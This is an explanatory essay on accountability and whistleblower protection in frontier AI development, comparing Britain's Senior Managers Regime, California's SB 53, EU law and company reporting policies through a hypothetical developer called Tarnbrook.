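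A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that SB 53's main duties cover. None of these AI laws makes the executive who approved the release pay any of the penalty. Shareholders might sue the directors, and in an extreme case prosecutors could bring charges under general criminal law, but the AI laws let the board decide whether that executive loses her bonus or her job.

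### The Senior Managers Regime

British finance has a stricter system. After the 2008 crisis, regulators struggled to penalise bank executives, who could say that a colleague or a committee was responsible for a failure. The Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms, removes that defence. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of their responsibilities.

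A regulator can penalise a senior manager for a firm's breach if it proves all of the following:

- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened.
- The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or end it.

Parliament first passed a law requiring managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but it shifted the burden of proof to the regulator before the test took effect. The firm is not allowed to pay a manager's fine.

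If Tarnbrook were a bank and its launch broke the rules, a regulator would start with Helen, who is responsible for releases. She knew about the failed test and could have waited two days, so she would struggle to show that she took reasonable steps. Imran could point to his refusal and his written objection. Joan is too junior for the reasonable-steps requirement to apply to her.

Evidence on the regime's effects is favourable but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator this, and the survey could not show how they would have behaved without the regime.

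Fines on individuals have been rare. In 2018, regulators fined Barclays chief executive Jes Staley £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a senior recruit, but he kept his job.

Another case is closer to an AI release. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system before it was ready, and many of them could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined Carlos Abarca, its chief information officer, £81,620 because he had relied too much on the supplier's assurances and had not made sure that the supplier was ready. Imran would make a similar mistake if he approved a filter because Pavel said it worked.

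### Should AI developers have the same rule?

The best argument for copying the regime is that it makes companies name the decision-maker in advance. Google DeepMind's framework refers to an "appropriate" governance body, and xAI's doesn't name anyone who approves a release. Under a British-style rule, each company would have to give a regulator the decision-maker's name, and that person would have a personal reason to read the test results.

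The test would be harder to apply to AI because it starts with a breach of the rules. Banks have detailed rules, but frontier developers mostly write their own frameworks, and personal fines would give them another reason to keep those frameworks vague. Governments would also need officials who understand model testing well enough to say what a reasonable executive would have done. Fear of a penalty can also lead people to produce paperwork instead of taking care. In July 2025 the British government proposed simplifying the regime, aiming to halve the burden on firms.

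A government could start by copying the parts of the banking regime that take less work to run. It could require frontier developers to file a statement of who is responsible for each kind of decision, and it could apply the reasonable-steps test to overrides. It would not need to approve every appointment, which takes up much of regulators' and firms' time in finance. The evidence from banking is too weak to show that these measures would prevent accidents, but they would at least end the uncertainty about who decided.

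### An officer with the blame but not the power

A company might appoint a safety officer mainly to have someone to blame. If Imran signs every approval but cannot delay a launch, pay for more tests or speak to the board, his signature protects Helen more than the public.

The TSB case shows how hard it can be to divide blame fairly. Abarca ran the bank's technology and had real authority. But a review by the law firm Slaughter and May found that the board had not questioned the timetable closely enough. The regulators announced no fine for the chief executive, who had left the bank in 2018.

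The reasonable-steps test gives a powerless officer some protection, because a regulator has to consider what someone in that position could have done. Imran could not reasonably be expected to stop a launch without the authority to do so, but he might be expected to object in writing, tell the board or resign. The company could also blame him in public long before any regulator reached a decision.

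Tarnbrook can avoid most of this with a rule that nobody answers for a decision they had no power to refuse. If Imran's refusal can hold the launch, he answers for approving a bad filter. If Helen overrides him, she answers for the release, and Imran answers only for the quality of his advice. The rule also prevents Helen from delegating the risk to Imran while keeping control of the launch date.

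### The 2024 "right to warn" letter

Staff who object take a personal risk. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, even though this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and the law would have given him little help.

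That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to give up agreements that ban criticism, create a way for staff to report concerns anonymously to the board and regulators, and accept that staff may go public if other routes fail.

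Staff who raise concerns have gained some protections. OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024, California passed SB 53 a year later, and Anthropic has promised that no agreement with its staff will prevent them from raising safety concerns. But The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets.

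In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues wrote that no federal law specifically protected AI staff. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

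### SB 53 and staff who manage risk

California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk (text of the law on FindLaw). They may report their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

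Other employees have less protection. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can safely report a violation of SB 53, but only covered employees can safely report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Joan tests a pathogen filter, so she would probably be covered if Tarnbrook were large enough for SB 53 to apply. An engineer who worked on the chat window and happened to see her results might not be. Earlier drafts of the bill also covered contractors, which matters because outside firms build and run some of the most dangerous tests.

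The danger must also be extreme enough to meet the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A filter that could help someone make a pathogen might meet it, but a hiring tool that rejects older applicants would not, no matter how many people it harmed.

Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who makes a report. They must also share reports and responses with their officers and directors every quarter, but not with anyone the report accuses, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes.

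If a case reaches court, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Tarnbrook's override record would help Joan because it would show what she said and when, and that Helen had read it.

Lawyers disagree about what a whistleblower could win under California's AI law. Greenberg Traurig tells employers that covered employees can seek court orders, legal fees and damages for any harm. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law's remedies are ambiguous and do not include compensatory damages, so staff should expect a long and expensive case.

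### EU whistleblower law

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Anyone it covers must have reasonable grounds to believe that their report is true, and can go to an authority without telling the company first. If the company then dismisses them, it must prove that it had another reason.

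They can also go to the press in some circumstances, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. SB 53 does not list journalists among the people staff may tell.

However, the directive covers breaches of the law, not dangers in general. In March 2027, Joan could report that Tarnbrook had released its language model without acceptable safeguards, because the duties for such models already apply. Her protection would be less certain if she complained that the hiring tool lacked proper risk management, because the Act's high-risk duties for recruitment do not begin until that December.

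The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter also saw gaps, and recommended that the AI Office open its own channel for anonymous reports. Their statement is reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission launched a channel in November 2025. The Code treats retaliation as a sign of a poor risk culture and suggests that companies remind staff of their whistleblowing policy every year.

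Neither law is designed to stop a launch. Under the directive, a company with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months, but Joan has only five days. The laws also mainly protect people who disclose information, so a tester who blocks a release on her own initiative needs a company rule to protect her as well. Tarnbrook's rule should forbid punishing anyone for a halt made in good faith, even if the concern turns out to be wrong.

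### A report at Anthropic, step by step

An Anthropic employee who believes a team skipped a safeguard described in the latest Risk Report can first ask informally whether this broke the Responsible Scaling Policy, an option the company added in February 2026. The employee can then file a report, either named or anonymous. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, found that Anthropic uses software from an outside company, NAVEX, for anonymous reports, and that staff at partner organisations such as outside evaluators also seem able to use it.

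A staff member could choose who receives her report, and the options would include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If her report concerned the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient would be a board member.

Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct the problem in proportion to its seriousness and document what it finds. The board hears about all reports every quarter, including unsubstantiated ones. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

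The quarterly update is the most useful part of this process, because an executive cannot keep a complaint from the directors by deciding it has no merit. But the policy does not specify who investigates a complaint or set a deadline for the investigation. Its special rule for complaints about the officer does not mention the chief executive, who makes the main decisions jointly with the officer. An executive who is independent of the officer may still report to the chief executive.

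The channel also covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that Anthropic handles illegal acts and other misconduct under policies it had not published. Since February 2026, the scaling policy has let the two officers accept a risk they think the benefits justify, so Joan might disagree with them but have no breach to report.

### OpenAI and the companies that publish less

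OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns covers AI safety, the law and company policies, and the company has separate procedures for safety concerns and for misconduct. Under the 2024 version, *Raising Concerns Policy*, staff could go to their manager, human resources, company lawyers or an anonymous Integrity Line, which OpenAI had opened that April. OpenAI says the policy bans retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general.

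Other companies have made less information public about their whistleblowing policies. xAI and Anthropic said they had policies but kept them private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer, according to a survey reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Anthropic has since published its policy on breaches of its scaling rules. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a 2025 campaign post, also listed Google DeepMind and Mistral among the companies without a public policy.

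Publishing an internal policy lets outsiders find gaps in it, but AIWI warns that such a policy usually creates no legal rights unless the company says so. It also warns that standard American employment contracts let a company dismiss people at will. If a company breaks its own policy by punishing an employee, the employee may therefore have to rely on SB 53 or another law.

### Do staff use the channels, and what happens to them?

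Nobody outside the companies knows how often staff use these channels. The campaign post found that no major AI company publishes figures on reports or their results. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employer's policy. The first official numbers should come from California, whose attorney general must begin publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

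Other industries offer a rough comparison. NAVEX says its customers receive a median of about 1.6 reports a year for every 100 employees, on everything from fraud to bullying. At that rate, a developer with 1,000 staff would receive about 16 a year. If it received none, its directors should ask whether staff know about the reporting channel and trust it.

AIWI also cites research in which more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally, and suggests that internal reporting may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure alone does not show this. If 95% of whistleblowers report internally, then 95% of retaliation cases will involve internal reports even when internal and external reporting are equally risky.

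Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026 over one of several recent dismissals in dispute. He alleges that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, fired him in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present to the leadership on safety. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. SB 53 was not yet in force when Kim lost his job, and his claim rests on California's law on retaliation and wrongful discharge.

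Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a colleague, which she denies.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers. Press reports named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all recently posted about AI safety. Three weeks before the announcement, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. The company told reporters that the three had mishandled sensitive information, partly in work with an outside organisation that evaluates models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment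 to safety* (2026), the researchers alleged that these reasons were pretexts and that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this.

The public evidence does not show who is right in any of these cases. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and an employee who has criticised the company can also have broken its rules. But colleagues who see a critic lose their job may keep quiet, whatever the real reason for the dismissal. The October case also points to a gap in the law, because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators. Companies could narrow this gap by agreeing in advance what staff may share with named evaluators.

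Tarnbrook could borrow another rule from British banks, which must appoint an independent director to oversee how they treat whistleblowers. For a year after an objection, Helen would need this director's agreement to dismiss Joan or Imran or cut their pay. Six months after the objection, the director should ask both of them how their work has changed, because retaliation can also mean duller projects and fewer invitations to meetings, which a rule about dismissal and pay would not cover.
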